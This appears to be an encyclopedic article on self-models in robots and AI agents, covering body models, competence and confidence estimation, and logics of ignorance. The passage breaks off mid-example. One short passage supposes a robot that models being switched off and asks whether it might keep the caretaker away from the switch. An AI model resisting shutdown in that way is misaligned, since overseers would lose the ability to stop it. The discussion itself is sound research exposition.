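# Self-models in artificial agents: how machines represent their own uncertainty, limits and termination

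## What a self-model is, and how agents without one differ

A self-model is a representation that an agent has of itself and uses to predict what will happen or to choose what to do. Roboticists build self-models so that a machine can compute where its hand will end up before moving it. Researchers who study language models look for self-models when they test whether a system can predict which questions it will get wrong, and philosophers of mind use the term in theories of what it is to be someone. A self-model can concern what the agent can do, what it does not know, or whether it will keep running. Many machines work well without one, including some that recharge themselves and some that talk fluently about themselves.

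### Agents, policies and world models

An *agent* is a system that takes in information and acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. One example is a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. It runs on a battery, its left wheel is worn, and it has an off switch on its back. At each step the robot gets an *observation* (a camera image, the battery voltage, a count of wheel turns) and takes an *action*, such as driving forward or heading for the charging dock. Its *policy* is the rule for picking an action based on what it has observed so far. Its designers have defined a *reward*, a number that scores each step, such as 10 points for a delivered parcel and minus 1 for every minute on the way. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. If 8 in 10 trips to the third floor succeed and every trip takes four minutes,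 setting out for the third floor is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 points, counting only that trip.

The robot never sees the whole building at once, so it must keep an estimate of the current situation, called its *belief state*. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes how an agent can use such an estimate to plan if it also has a *world model*, which predicts the next belief state for any proposed action. The agent proposes several sequences of actions, runs each through the model and carries out the one with the best expected result. An agent can also simply react, using a policy that returns an action for each observation without predicting the consequences.

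A world model need not include the agent. The robot's map could hold every corridor and lift and treat the robot as a dot that always goes where the planner sends it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) lists the self-model as one of seven components of an agent's world model. The others include models of the agent's tools and of other agents.

### Four tests

A representation inside an agent is a self-model if it passes four tests:

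1. It represents the agent itself: its body, its program, its knowledge or its future.
2. The agent uses it in choosing actions.
3. It can be wrong, and the agent can correct it.
4. It answers "what if" questions, about actions the agent has not taken and situations it is not in.

A single number can qualify as a self-model. Suppose the delivery robot stores the fact that it drifts 4 centimetres to the left for every metre it drives. The number is about the robot, and the route planner uses it. If a mechanic replaces the wheel, the number becomes wrong, and the robot's next few measurements bring it back towards zero. The robot can also use the number to compute what would happen on a run it has never made. After five metres without steering correction, it would be 20 centimetres off course. If the robot is 60 centimetres wide and the doorway is 90, it has only 15 centimetres to spare on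 each side, so it would hit the frame.

The literature mostly states these requirements one at a time. Upreti and colleagues stress use, counting a record as part of an agent's model of the world when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, reserves the word "representation" for a stand-in for the body that the agent can work with even when it cannot move or sense the body directly. Roboticists care most about predicting the results of possible actions, because trying them out on a real machine is slow and breaks parts. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes robots that predict the outcome of a motion plan without executing it. The robots in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) each carry a simulator that includes the robot itself. Before moving, a robot typically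 generates 30 possible next actions and simulates each one 10 seconds ahead. When two of these robots approach each other, one usually predicts the collision and turns aside first.

### Readings, reflexes and sentences

A sensor reading is easy to mistake for a self-model. "Battery at 22%" is about the robot, but it covers only the present moment. Hoffmann makes the same distinction for bodies, where limb lengths belong to a long-term body model and the current posture is a body state. A robot needs both to find its own hand, because it has to put the current joint angles into the equations that describe its limbs. Similarly, the battery reading becomes useful for planning when the robot also has a model of how fast driving drains the charge. If a minute of driving uses 1% and the dock is 15 minutes away, 22% is enough, but a detour that adds ten minutes will leave the robot stranded.

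Behaviour can protect or control an agent without relying on a self-model. Hoffmann gives the example of the octopus, which may reach for a target by pointing the base of an arm at it, sending a bend down the arm and stopping when the suckers touch something. An animal that reaches this way need not represent its arm's length or position in space. Skilled control of a body is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a model of that body.

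A robot in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* can say, "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall." It simulates the left turn without making it, then converts the result into speech. A program that only continues text could produce the same words without simulating a left turn. In *Robot Self*, Prescott (2021) makes roughly this criticism of social robots, whose speech can approach that of human adults without the awareness of self, others and situation that people have when they speak.

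A fact about an agent guides the agent's actions only if the agent has registered that the fact is about itself. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, retells a case from the philosopher John Perry, who sees that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar and only later realises that he is the one making the mess. In Ward's machine version, an AI system has the information that systems of a certain type should send their users regular updates, but not the information that it is a system of that type, so it sends none.

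### Hard cases

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and switches the heating on or off. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat because it has no representation of its own ability to warm the room. It doesn't represent itself at all, so the other tests cannot be applied.

An agent can maintain itself without modelling itself. A simple version of the delivery robot might head for its dock whenever its charge drops below 20%. It acts on a reading of its own state, and a faulty gauge can mislead it, but it can't use that reading to work out what would happen in a new situation, such as whether it could still reach the dock from the far end of the car park. At 21%, it might already have too little charge to get back from there, but its rule would not yet tell it to return. Prescott's criteria for a robot self are less demanding. On his account,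 a robot arguably already has an "agential self" if it decides with significant autonomy and selects actions by internal variables, including some for its own maintenance. He adds that a core self of this sort, "a self that does not know it is a self", requires no self-awareness.

The industrial arm comes closest to passing. As Hoffmann describes, the manufacturer ships it with a model of its own geometry in the controller, and such models typically describe each link by two lengths and two angles. The controller uses the model to move the arm and can compute from it which joint angles would bring the gripper to a point it has never visited. If a collision shortens the forearm by a centimetre, the gripper keeps missing because the controller still uses the old length and has no way to correct it from the misses. A technician has to recalibrate the arm. An automatic calibration routine would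 be enough to turn the arm's model into a self-model, and some research robots do re-estimate their own bodies. Hoffmann calls the fixed version a body model too.

A chess program represents itself only as one side of the game, White or Black. It searches huge numbers of continuations, and these include its own later moves, so in a thin sense it predicts itself. But its calculations don't represent the computer that runs them, the program's habitual blunders or the possibility that someone will unplug the machine. The search covers only legal moves, so it cannot include being unplugged.

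It is less clear whether a standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns its policy by trial and error from rewards, has a self-model. The simplest kind stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. If the delivery robot learns this way, the worn wheel reduces the reward it earns on trips through narrow doorways, and the values of those trips fall. One could fairly say that the table of values models the robot, since it predicts how much reward would follow an action. But the table has no separate entry for the wheel. When the mechanic replaces it, the robot has no single number to change and must drive the affected routes again until each value has recovered. So the agent has no representation of itself that it could separate from the corridors and doors, and it can't predict what its actions would do to anything except reward. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022)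 draws a similar contrast. Reinforcement learning captures statistical relationships between states, actions and future states, whereas a self-model serves as a surrogate for the robot, in which it can test behaviour without costly physical trials. Some of the robots in that work combine the two by first learning a self-model and then training a reinforcement learner on it.

The last example is a chatbot that tells a user its operators may switch it off. This may well be true, but human writing contains so many stories of machines being switched off that a program that continues text can produce the sentence without any representation of its own future. The sentence alone doesn't show that the chatbot uses or corrects a self-model. To test for either, a researcher would have to give the chatbot a long task and good evidence that the shutdown is five minutes away, or that the operators have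 called it off, and see whether it reorders the work. Upreti and colleagues call the self-models of current language-model agents "fragmentary", citing evidence that these models have internal signals of their own reliability but fail to use them when choosing actions. That evidence suggests that a system can describe itself accurately without using the description to decide what to do.

### Ability, knowledge and continuation

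A self-model can represent an agent's abilities, its uncertainty or its termination, and an agent can model any one of these without the other two. Models of ability are the most familiar. For example, a delivery robot that has measured its drift and its success rate on a ramp will avoid the ramp when its load is heavy. The same robot may still treat its map as certain, and may schedule parcels for tomorrow even though the building's manager will scrap it tonight.

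A self-model can cover what an agent knows. A robot might assume that its wheels are perfect and that it will run forever, but keep a probability that each door is open. By itself, that probability describes only the door. It becomes part of a self-model when the robot plans around its own ignorance, for instance by predicting that a quick look would show whether the door is open and would take less time than a wasted trip, though looking can't remove every kind of uncertainty.

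A robot that models only its continuation might have learned from its logs that the caretaker switches it off at six, so it moves urgent deliveries to the afternoon. It does not model the worn wheel or its uncertainty about the map, and it may or may not distinguish being switched off overnight from being scrapped. Whether it would try to keep the caretaker away from the switch also depends on its rewards and the actions available to it.

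Writers on self-models often leave out continuation, meaning whether the agent's run will go on. The self-model Upreti and colleagues describe covers capabilities, knowledge boundaries and uncertainty, but not continuation. Prescott's scheme, which builds on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's work, does include a "spatiotemporal" self with a personal past and future. He cites evidence that the components of the human self are at least partly separable in the brain. For example, people who lose the memory of past episodes can be left stuck in the present. The parallel with the robots is loose, because Neisser's components do not correspond neatly to ability, knowledge and continuation.

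### Minsky, Metzinger and consciousness

Researchers were already discussing machines with models of themselves in the early years of artificial intelligence. In *Matter, Mind and Models*, Minsky (1965) defined an object A* as a model of A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A that interest B. In a self-model, A and B are the same. A person answers "How tall am I?" from a model of himself, which Minsky labelled M*. To answer the harder question "What kind of thing am I?", he has to describe M* itself, which requires a model of that model, M**. Minsky used this to explain why people believe they have a mind as well as a body. In his account, M* has two loosely connected parts, one for physical matters and one for goals and social life, and a person describing his own M* reports this division as a fact about himself.

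Minsky gave two reasons why a self-model can contain a model of itself without going on forever. First, the inner model can be much simpler than the machine, and the model inside that one can be empty. Second, a complete model is possible, since one can construct a Turing machine (the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer) that prints a full description of itself and also carries out any other computation. Such a machine could run its own description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical circumstance. However, no machine can analyse each step of its own operation as the step happens, "for it would never get past the first step". Minsky also thought that advanced problem-solving requires a machine to represent its own goals and resources, because planning means dividing up effort. He built no system to show this, and he admitted that he could not say in detail how the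 nested models relate.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger built a theory of consciousness, the self-model theory of subjectivity, around the self-model. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) claims that there are no selves in the world, only self-models that the systems using them cannot recognise as models. He calls this property transparency. The system cannot introspect on the processing that builds the model, so it takes the model's content to be itself. Transparency is one of several conditions for conscious experience in the theory. A representation must also be available to many processes at once, such as attention and the control of action, and must present its content as happening now. On this theory, a system that meets the conditions for conscious experience and has a transparent self-model has the experience of being someone.

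Many self-models would not meet those conditions. *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) discusses a four-legged robot by Josh Bongard and colleagues that infers its own shape and learns to limp after losing part of a leg. Metzinger concludes that a system need not be alive to have a self-model and that a self-model can be entirely unconscious. He also describes the reverse, where people report consciousness with no self at its centre, as in some mystical experiences.

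So having a self-model in the functional sense defined by the four tests does not settle whether an agent is conscious. Metzinger's verdict on the robot rests on his own theory, since there is no agreed way to measure experience in a machine, but this conclusion holds even if he is wrong. A delivery robot's stored number for wheel drift passes all four tests, and few people would credit the robot with experience because of it. Whether far richer self-knowledge would bring experience with it is disputed. Prescott distinguishes the self that an agent perceives and knows about from the self that is the subject of experience. He says that an explanatory gap remains between them, but allows that a robot with enough self-knowledge and language might need nothing else to be a subject of experience. A machine's own claims about whether it is conscious will not help much. Minsky expected intelligent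 machines to be as stubborn as people in their convictions about consciousness and free will, and held that the strength of such a conviction is evidence only about the machine's model of itself.

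## Models of the agent's own body and abilities

A body model that engineers supply, like the industrial arm's, becomes wrong when a part bends or wears, or when someone fits a new tool. Some machines, especially soft ones, are also hard to describe accurately. A robot can instead learn a model of its body from its own movements and keep correcting it. Even a perfect body model would not predict how often the robot will succeed at a job, so some researchers have also built robots that estimate their chances of success.

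### Learning a body by moving it

The four-legged robot that Metzinger discusses came from Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, who presented it in 2006. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and the tilt of its trunk was the only evidence it used to infer its shape. Its designers gave it a physics simulator and limited the possible bodies to flat arrangements of eight limbs, but they did not specify how the limbs connected. The robot learned this in a cycle:

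1. It makes a random movement and records how its trunk tilts.
2. A search program builds 15 candidate bodies in the simulator and adjusts them until they tilt much as the real one did.
3. The program looks for a new movement on which the predictions of the 15 candidates differ as much as possible.
4. The robot makes that movement, adds the result to its record and returns to step 2.
5. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a way of walking, which the robot then carries out.

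The third step reduces the number of physical trials needed, because rival models predict the same result for many movements. Suppose two candidate models remain, one with a long back leg and one with a short back leg. If both predict a tilt of 3 degrees when the robot lifts its front legs, that movement will not help the robot choose between them. If the long-leg model predicts a tilt of 15 degrees when the robot pushes with its back leg, and the short-leg model predicts 4, a measured tilt of 14 degrees all but rules out the short leg.

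The team ran 30 experiments with movements chosen this way and 30 with each of two versions that moved at random, using the same number of movements and about the same amount of computation. The robot found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of the 30 runs with chosen movements, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 for the two random versions. Choosing movements helped a good deal, but the robot still got its own body wrong more than half the time. Without drawings to check its answer against, it could use agreement among the candidates as a rough guide, because runs with more agreement tended to have smaller errors (a rank correlation of 0.425). The team used the model from the run with the most agreement for walking.

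The researchers then removed the lower part of one of the robot's legs. A self-model predicts a sensor reading for every movement, so a broken leg produces readings that do not match the predictions. Either this mismatch or an outside signal could restart the modelling cycle. This time the search kept the arrangement of limbs fixed and varied only their sizes, which made the problem easier. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and estimates of its length were off by an average of 2.2 centimetres with chosen movements, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 with random ones. The robot used the corrected model to find a new gait and kept moving forward, though not exactly as far as the model predicted. Bongard told Scientific American that the main advance was that the robot recovered by building a model of itself. Robots that recover by physical trial and error can need hundreds or thousands of attempts.

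The same comparison works with a low-cost motion sensor. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025) use one to identify the partial or complete loss of a leg by comparing the orientation of the robot's body with that of its model.

### Self-models without a hand-built simulator

The 2006 robot depended on a human-written physics simulator. Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced the simulator with a neural network. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), Columbia University's account of the work, describes an arm with four joints that moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the network matched the real arm to within about 4 centimetres. The arm then picked up objects and dropped them into a container. It succeeded every time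 when it could recalibrate its position between steps, and 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model for the whole movement, without feedback. When the researchers swapped in a deformed part, the robot detected the change, retrained the network and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

A network that predicts only where the hand will be is no help if the elbow is about to hit a shelf. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* therefore trains a network to answer a more general question: if the joints were at angles A, how far would the point X be from the surface of the robot? The answer is a signed distance,

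d = F(C(X), K(A)),

where C is a network that processes the point, K one that processes the joint angles, and F one that combines them. The distance is zero on the robot's surface. The team filmed a four-joint arm with five depth cameras while it moved at random and collected 7,888 examples from the real arm, as well as 10,000 in simulation. The resulting model was accurate to about one percent of the workspace.

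The robot plans with this model by choosing joint angles that give the right distances. To touch a ball, it adjusts A until d is zero at points on the ball. To avoid a block, it rejects any pose that puts part of the arm on or inside the block. In 100 simulated tasks with an obstacle, the planner returned 95 paths that should have avoided collisions, and 92 of them did.

The robot can also use the model to identify the kind of damage. It observes its actual shape and searches for the joint angles that would produce that shape in the model. After the researchers unplugged one motor, the search kept returning about 90 degrees for that joint regardless of the command, so the motor had to be at fault. After they attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands but the observed shape did not match the model's, which pointed to a change in the body itself. Updating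 the model took fifty new examples and about eight minutes of training. The stick lengthened the arm's reach much as a tool does for a person. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, note that the human body schema, the brain's representation of the body's structure and position, can change when someone uses a tool, but cannot incorporate a detached tool such as a mouse pointer.

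Five calibrated depth cameras are a lot of equipment for a robot outside a laboratory. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, uses a single ordinary camera instead. A network predicts which points in space the robot occupies, turns the prediction into a silhouette and is trained to match the silhouette in the video. With 10,000 images for training and validation, it learned the shapes of two four-joint arms well enough for one of them to trace a spiral and steer around obstacles. When the researchers bent a link, further training on new images brought the predicted shape back towards the real one. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes another project by Hu and colleagues in which a legged robot with 12 joints learned to predict its own motion from a single camera mounted on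 its body. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* reports on a soft hand that has no sensors. A control system steers it by watching it through a camera.

A robot that learns from video must first identify which body in the picture is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a network to do this for a humanoid with 29 joints. The robot's joint angles at a given moment match one of the bodies in the video frame from that moment, and probably none in a frame from another moment. The network learned from this difference without labels and picked the right body more than 99.5% of the time, even when the other body was an identical robot. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the picture and the joint angles, scored between 43% and 63% on the same choice between two bodies.

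Errors in that first step carry over into the self-model. The robot's self-model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the predicted and real bodies coincide. When the researchers swapped the two bodies in 30% of the training examples, the score fell to 0.72, and phantom body parts appeared around the other figure. With half the examples swapped, the score fell to 0.11. Using the intact model, the robot touched a lamp in 44 of 50 trials and reached it through a hole in a board in 10 of 14.

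### Checking the model, and whether it is worth having

Hu and colleagues measured their model's accuracy on images because they had no other way to measure the arm's shape in three dimensions. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) shows that this method can miss errors in position. Chen and Tan built two models of a simulated seven-joint arm, identical except for the position and direction of the joint axes. They estimated the axes from images in the first model and from measured hand positions in the second. The two models produced images of almost the same quality, but the first misplaced the hand by 34 millimetres on average and the second by 2.5.

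A robot can't verify its self-model by checking that its plans work inside that model. For a set of reaching targets, both models gave solutions with a predicted error of no more than about 0.03 millimetres, but when the arm executed them, it missed by 7.6 millimetres with the first model and 2.3 with the second. Detecting such errors takes a measurement from outside the model, which Chen and Tan took with a marker on the hand of their real robot. *Learning Body Models* (Hoffmann, 2021) addresses calibration that needs no external equipment, including by self-touch. If a robot touches its left forearm with its right hand, the models of both arms should put the point of contact in the same place, and any gap means that one or both models are wrong.

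The roboticist Rodney Brooks advised using the world as its own model. Hoffmann also extends this advice to bodies, suggesting that a robot sometimes does better to use its body directly than to represent it. After damage, that means adjusting the controller until the robot moves well again, without working out what broke. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) compares this approach with self-modelling. Self-modelling can cope with very large changes but can take a lot of data, whereas methods that adapt the controller often depend on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation made before the damage.

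*On the Origins of Self-Modeling* tries to measure when a self-model is worth training. Its experiments on six simulated robots use the same amount of recorded movement either to train a reinforcement learner directly or to train a self-model in which the learner then practises. The self-model's advantage grew with the robot's degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and a straight line fitted to the six robots accounted for 90% of the variation in that advantage (R² = 0.90). On a real robot with 12 degrees of freedom, the self-model improved performance by 3,000%.

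These figures are less reliable than they look, because they come from only six robots, which differ in more than their number of joints. The benefit is also measured as a percentage of what the direct learner achieved. On the real robot, the direct learner never managed to walk forward, so the 3,000% comes partly from dividing by a very small number. If direct learning does worse on more complicated bodies, the percentage will rise even if the self-model does no better in absolute terms. The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that a self-model helps most when a robot is hard to control and data are scarce. One self-model was also enough for learning both to walk and to jump, without new recordings.

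A controller might also separate body from task without being designed to. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop, in a repeating cycle, and looked for groups of neurons that were active together. The largest group in each layer changed much less between tasks than the other neurons did. This difference was weaker in robots that only walked. Damaging the stable group also hurt performance more than damaging the others. The researchers call this group a "self", arguing that the robot's body is the only thing all its tasks have in common. But the tasks also shared the floor and gravity, and the stable neurons might encode those. The experiment never changed the body. Lengthening a leg partway through training would be a better test, since neurons that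 model the body should then change.

### From body to ability

The arm that Evarts describes always succeeded when it could correct itself along the way and succeeded 44% of the time when it could not, using the same self-model in both cases. The success rate also depends on what counts as success. The humanoid's lamp lit up when the centre of the robot's hand came within 10 centimetres of it. The hand missed by about 5 centimetres on average, so the same arm would rarely get a key into a lock.

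A *competence model* estimates the probability of success directly, for a given task and given conditions:

c(task, conditions) = P(success | task, conditions).

The simplest competence model is a log of past attempts, from which a robot can estimate its success rate at a task. The estimate depends on the robot's policy, so if the robot learns a better way of doing the task, its old success rate no longer applies.

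Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel up a ramp, again for 10 points minus 1 per minute on a four-minute trip. If it gets stuck, it delivers nothing and waits another 12 minutes for someone to free it. With a probability of success p, going alone is worth

10p − 4 − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 16 points.

The robot could ask a colleague for a push. Delivery is then certain, but the robot loses 3 points, two for the minutes spent waiting and one that the designers deduct for the colleague's trouble. Asking is worth 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 points, so the robot should go alone only if p is above 19/22, or about 0.86. Its log shows that 38 of 40 trips with light parcels succeeded, which gives p = 0.95 and makes going alone worth 4.9 points. With heavy parcels, 15 of 20 trips succeeded, so going alone is worth only 0.5 points and the robot should ask.

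The robot should be more cautious when its log is short. If it has carried medium parcels three times and succeeded each time, its raw success rate is 100%, which favours going alone. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which lowers the estimate to 4/5. Going alone is then worth 1.6 points, so the robot should ask. But a robot that always asks will never find out whether it can manage medium parcels, and over hundreds of trips the benefit of learning this may outweigh the points lost in a few risky attempts.

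Connor Basich, Justin Svegliato, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues build this choice into the robot's planning in what they call competence-aware systems. The robot chooses an action together with a level of autonomy. At the lowest level a person does the job, at the next the robot asks for approval before acting, at the third it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the highest it acts alone. From approvals, refusals and overrides, the robot learns how people are likely to respond to each action in each situation, and it plans using those probabilities and the demands on people's time. In this work "competence" means the level of autonomy that would be best if the robot knew exactly how people would respond, not its probability of success. The robot learns what its supervisor will allow, so if the supervisor is too nervous about ramps, it will keep asking for help it doesn't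 need.

Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues divide a robot's confidence into five factors, an approach they call factorized machine self-confidence. The factors are whether the robot has understood the task, whether its model of the world is valid, how good its planning program is, what outcomes it expects, and how it has done in the past. To assess outcomes, the robot simulates its plan many times and compares the total rewards with the least that its user would accept. In the ramp example, a success earns 6 points and a failure −16. If the user will accept anything above zero, heavy parcels give an average surplus of 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points and an average shortfall of 0.25 × 16 = 4, which is nearly even. For light parcels the figures are 5.7 and 0.8. Because the factors are separate, the user can see what to do about low confidence. If the cause is a heavy parcel, the user can give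 a push, but pushing won't help if the robot's map is out of date.

### Conditions the robot has not met before

A competence model is least reliable in conditions unlike those it was fitted on, which are often the conditions where the robot most needs it. Suppose every trip in the log was on a dry ramp, and rain then lowers the true chance of getting a light parcel up the ramp to 0.6. The estimate from the log is still 0.95, so the robot sets off alone, expecting 4.9 points. The trip is really worth −2.8, and asking for help would have earned 3. Failures in the rain will eventually lower the estimate. But if the robot doesn't record whether the ramp is wet, they will lower it for dry days too, and the robot will start asking for help in good weather.

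Body models have a milder version of this problem. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reports that larger changes in joint angles make an accurate model harder to obtain, and that its test set includes poses with only minor changes. Learning the structure of the whole body helps. In the full-body visual work, a network trained only to locate the hand made much larger errors on targets far from its training examples, while the errors of one that reused what the full-body model had learned about the joints grew less. Chen and Tan's model stores each joint's axis explicitly, so they could apply it up to 61 degrees beyond the range of observations used to fit it. Geometric models can extrapolate this far because a rigid link keeps its length at every angle, whereas no comparable rule predicts a success rate on a wet ramp from the rate on a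 dry one.

Disagreement between several models can signal a problem, as it did in the 2006 robot, but only if at least one of the models can represent what has changed. After the leg broke, that robot's candidate models differed only in the sizes of their limbs. If a motor had jammed instead, all of the models would have been wrong, and their predictions might still have matched.

One remedy, from later work by Basich and colleagues, is for the robot to look for the missing condition when human feedback is inconsistent. If people approve an action on some days and refuse it on others, in what the robot registers as the same situation, it searches its other sensor data for a feature that separates the two cases and adds that feature to its model. On the ramp, the feature could be the state of the floor. This works only if the robot has a sensor that can detect the difference and someone is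 there to object.

The robot can also keep checking its estimate during the job. Nicholas Conlon, Ahmed and colleagues have the robot compare what happens with its world model's predictions and reassess its chances when the two differ too much. A robot whose wheels begin to slip at the bottom of the ramp could then stop and call for help before it gets stuck. The method can't help with failures that happen without warning.

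When a robot is damaged, a description of the damage may be available before any new data are. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) turns a simulated vehicle's record of its own condition, such as a punctured tyre or a broken axle, into a sentence and uses that sentence to adjust the model that predicts how the vehicle will move. The simulator supplies the record, but a real vehicle would need sensors or a mechanic to find the fault first.

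Damage also affects how relevant a robot's past experience is. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a robot control system that stores each experience with the body estimates it depends on. When the system corrects one of these estimates, it can reinterpret the conditions of an earlier attempt without changing the recorded outcome. If the delivery robot discovers that its left wheel has been worn since March, its failures on the ramp since then become evidence about climbing with a worn wheel, and they should count for less after a repair.

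In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee for robots that use a language model to plan. The model proposes several next steps and scores them. The researchers use example tasks with known answers to set a cut-off that the correct step clears in, say, 85% of cases. In a new task, the robot acts if only one step clears the cut-off and otherwise asks a person to choose. The guarantee holds as long as new tasks come from the same range of situations as the examples. If the cut-off was set in a kitchen, the guarantee doesn't cover a workshop, where the robot may act without asking.

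## How an agent represents what it does not know

An agent needs to represent its own ignorance to ask for help at the right moment. A delivery robot might drive up a wet ramp alone, for example, because nothing in its model marks wet ramps as something it knows little about. Logicians have tried to represent ignorance as sentences the agent can reason with, such as "I do not know whether the door is locked". Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use probabilities, though a single probability is not enough.

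### Failing to derive a fact

An agent built on logic stores its beliefs as sentences and derives new ones by rules of inference. Suppose someone asks the delivery robot whether meeting room 3 is free. The robot searches for a proof that the room is free, then for a proof that it is occupied, and finds neither. The robot does not know the answer, but it has no belief about its ignorance. To represent that ignorance, it needs another sentence, "I do not know whether room 3 is free". It can combine this with a sentence such as "the receptionist knows which rooms are free" and conclude that it should ask the receptionist.

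Many databases treat whatever they cannot derive as false. Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate this *closed-world assumption* with a flight guide. If the guide shows no direct flight between two cities, a program can conclude that there is none, because the publisher meant the guide to be complete. A robot's memory is rarely complete. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, imagines a household robot whose owner comes home and asks whether anyone phoned. A robot that answers "no" because it cannot derive that anyone did will be wrong if the phone rang while it was out of earshot.

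Schubert's robot instead reasons from beliefs about how it comes to know things. It believes that it hears the phone whenever it is conscious and within earshot, and that it remembers such events for several days. Its records show that it was conscious and within earshot the whole time. Because it remembers no call, it concludes that there was none. If its records had shown that it spent an hour in the garden, out of earshot, it could not have drawn that conclusion from the same beliefs, and it could have explained why.

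### Three logics of ignorance

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wanted robots to establish their ignorance by reasoning. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he argues that a robot will often have to conclude that its memory cannot settle a question and that it must look for information elsewhere. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995) gives the example of a telephone number. A robot that has the number, or a procedure for getting it, can probably deduce this straightforwardly. It is harder for the robot to conclude that it doesn't have the number and can't work it out. Contradictory beliefs imply every sentence, so proving that even one sentence does not follow from the robot's beliefs also proves that those beliefs are consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic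 cannot prove its own consistency.

McCarthy avoids this problem with relative consistency, which Gödel had used in set theory. The robot proves only that if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them. Suppose the delivery robot believes that Bo has exactly one phone extension, and that none of its beliefs distinguishes 4420 from 4421. If its beliefs implied that Bo's extension is 4420, the same proof with the two numbers swapped would show that it is 4421, which contradicts the belief that Bo has only one. So if the robot's beliefs are consistent, they do not imply that the extension is 4420, and the robot should look it up.

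The robot still has to rely on its consistency without proving it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent aware of what it believes cannot consistently believe that its beliefs are consistent, even if its mind is not a machine. The robot also has to be careful about what counts as knowing a phone number because, as Schubert points out, someone might believe that Bill's number is "the easiest phone number" without knowing which digits to dial.

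Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic lets an agent draw conclusions about the world from what it does not believe. Moore (1983), in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, presents it as a model of an ideally rational agent reflecting on its own beliefs. The logic adds an operator L, where Lp means "I believe p". Starting from a set of premises A, the agent's complete set of beliefs E has to satisfy

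E = all consequences of A ∪ {Lp : p is in E} ∪ {¬Lp : p is not in E}.

The agent believes whatever follows from its premises together with a full and accurate list of what it believes and does not believe. In the standard example, b means "I have an older brother", and the only premise is b → Lb, "if I had an older brother, I would believe it". The agent cannot derive b from this premise, so it does not believe b and can add ¬Lb to its beliefs. From ¬Lb and the premise, it concludes ¬b, that it has no older brother. If a relative later reveals that it does have one, the agent adds b to its premises and withdraws the conclusion. Logicians call reasoning *nonmonotonic* when new information can remove conclusions.

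The inference is only as good as the premise that the agent would know. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, writes down such a premise for a machine and its battery:

Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s).

This means that in situation s, the machine knows that it will be aware of a low battery whenever it has one. If it is not aware of a low battery, it can conclude that the battery is fine. McCarthy then negates the inner sentence to describe a machine that knows its sensor may be broken. That machine cannot conclude from the absence of a warning that its battery is fine.

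A premise about what the agent would know, such as "I would have heard if this door were locked", also differs from a rule of thumb about what is usual, such as "office doors are usually open". Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Raymond Reiter's default logic, a well-known logic of such rules of thumb, in fact formalises statements of the first, autoepistemic kind.

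Moore's equation has E on both sides, so it can check a finished set of beliefs but doesn't show how to build one. Moore (1984) acknowledges in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic* that this made it difficult to prove that suitable sets exist, and offers an alternative semantics to help. Some premises allow several sets and some allow none. With the premise Lp → p, an agent can believe p because it believes p, or it can leave p out. With ¬Lp → p, no set works, because if the agent leaves p out, p follows from the premise and must be included, but if it includes p, nothing supports it.

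Hector Levesque's *only knowing* operator, from *All I know*, makes it possible to state that an agent's beliefs contain nothing further. Picture the agent's state of knowledge as the set of possible worlds it cannot rule out. The agent knows α if α is true in every world in the set. It *only knows* α, written Oα, if the set contains every world in which α is true and no others. Suppose all the robot knows is that a parcel is in room 1 or room 2, or that there is one in each:

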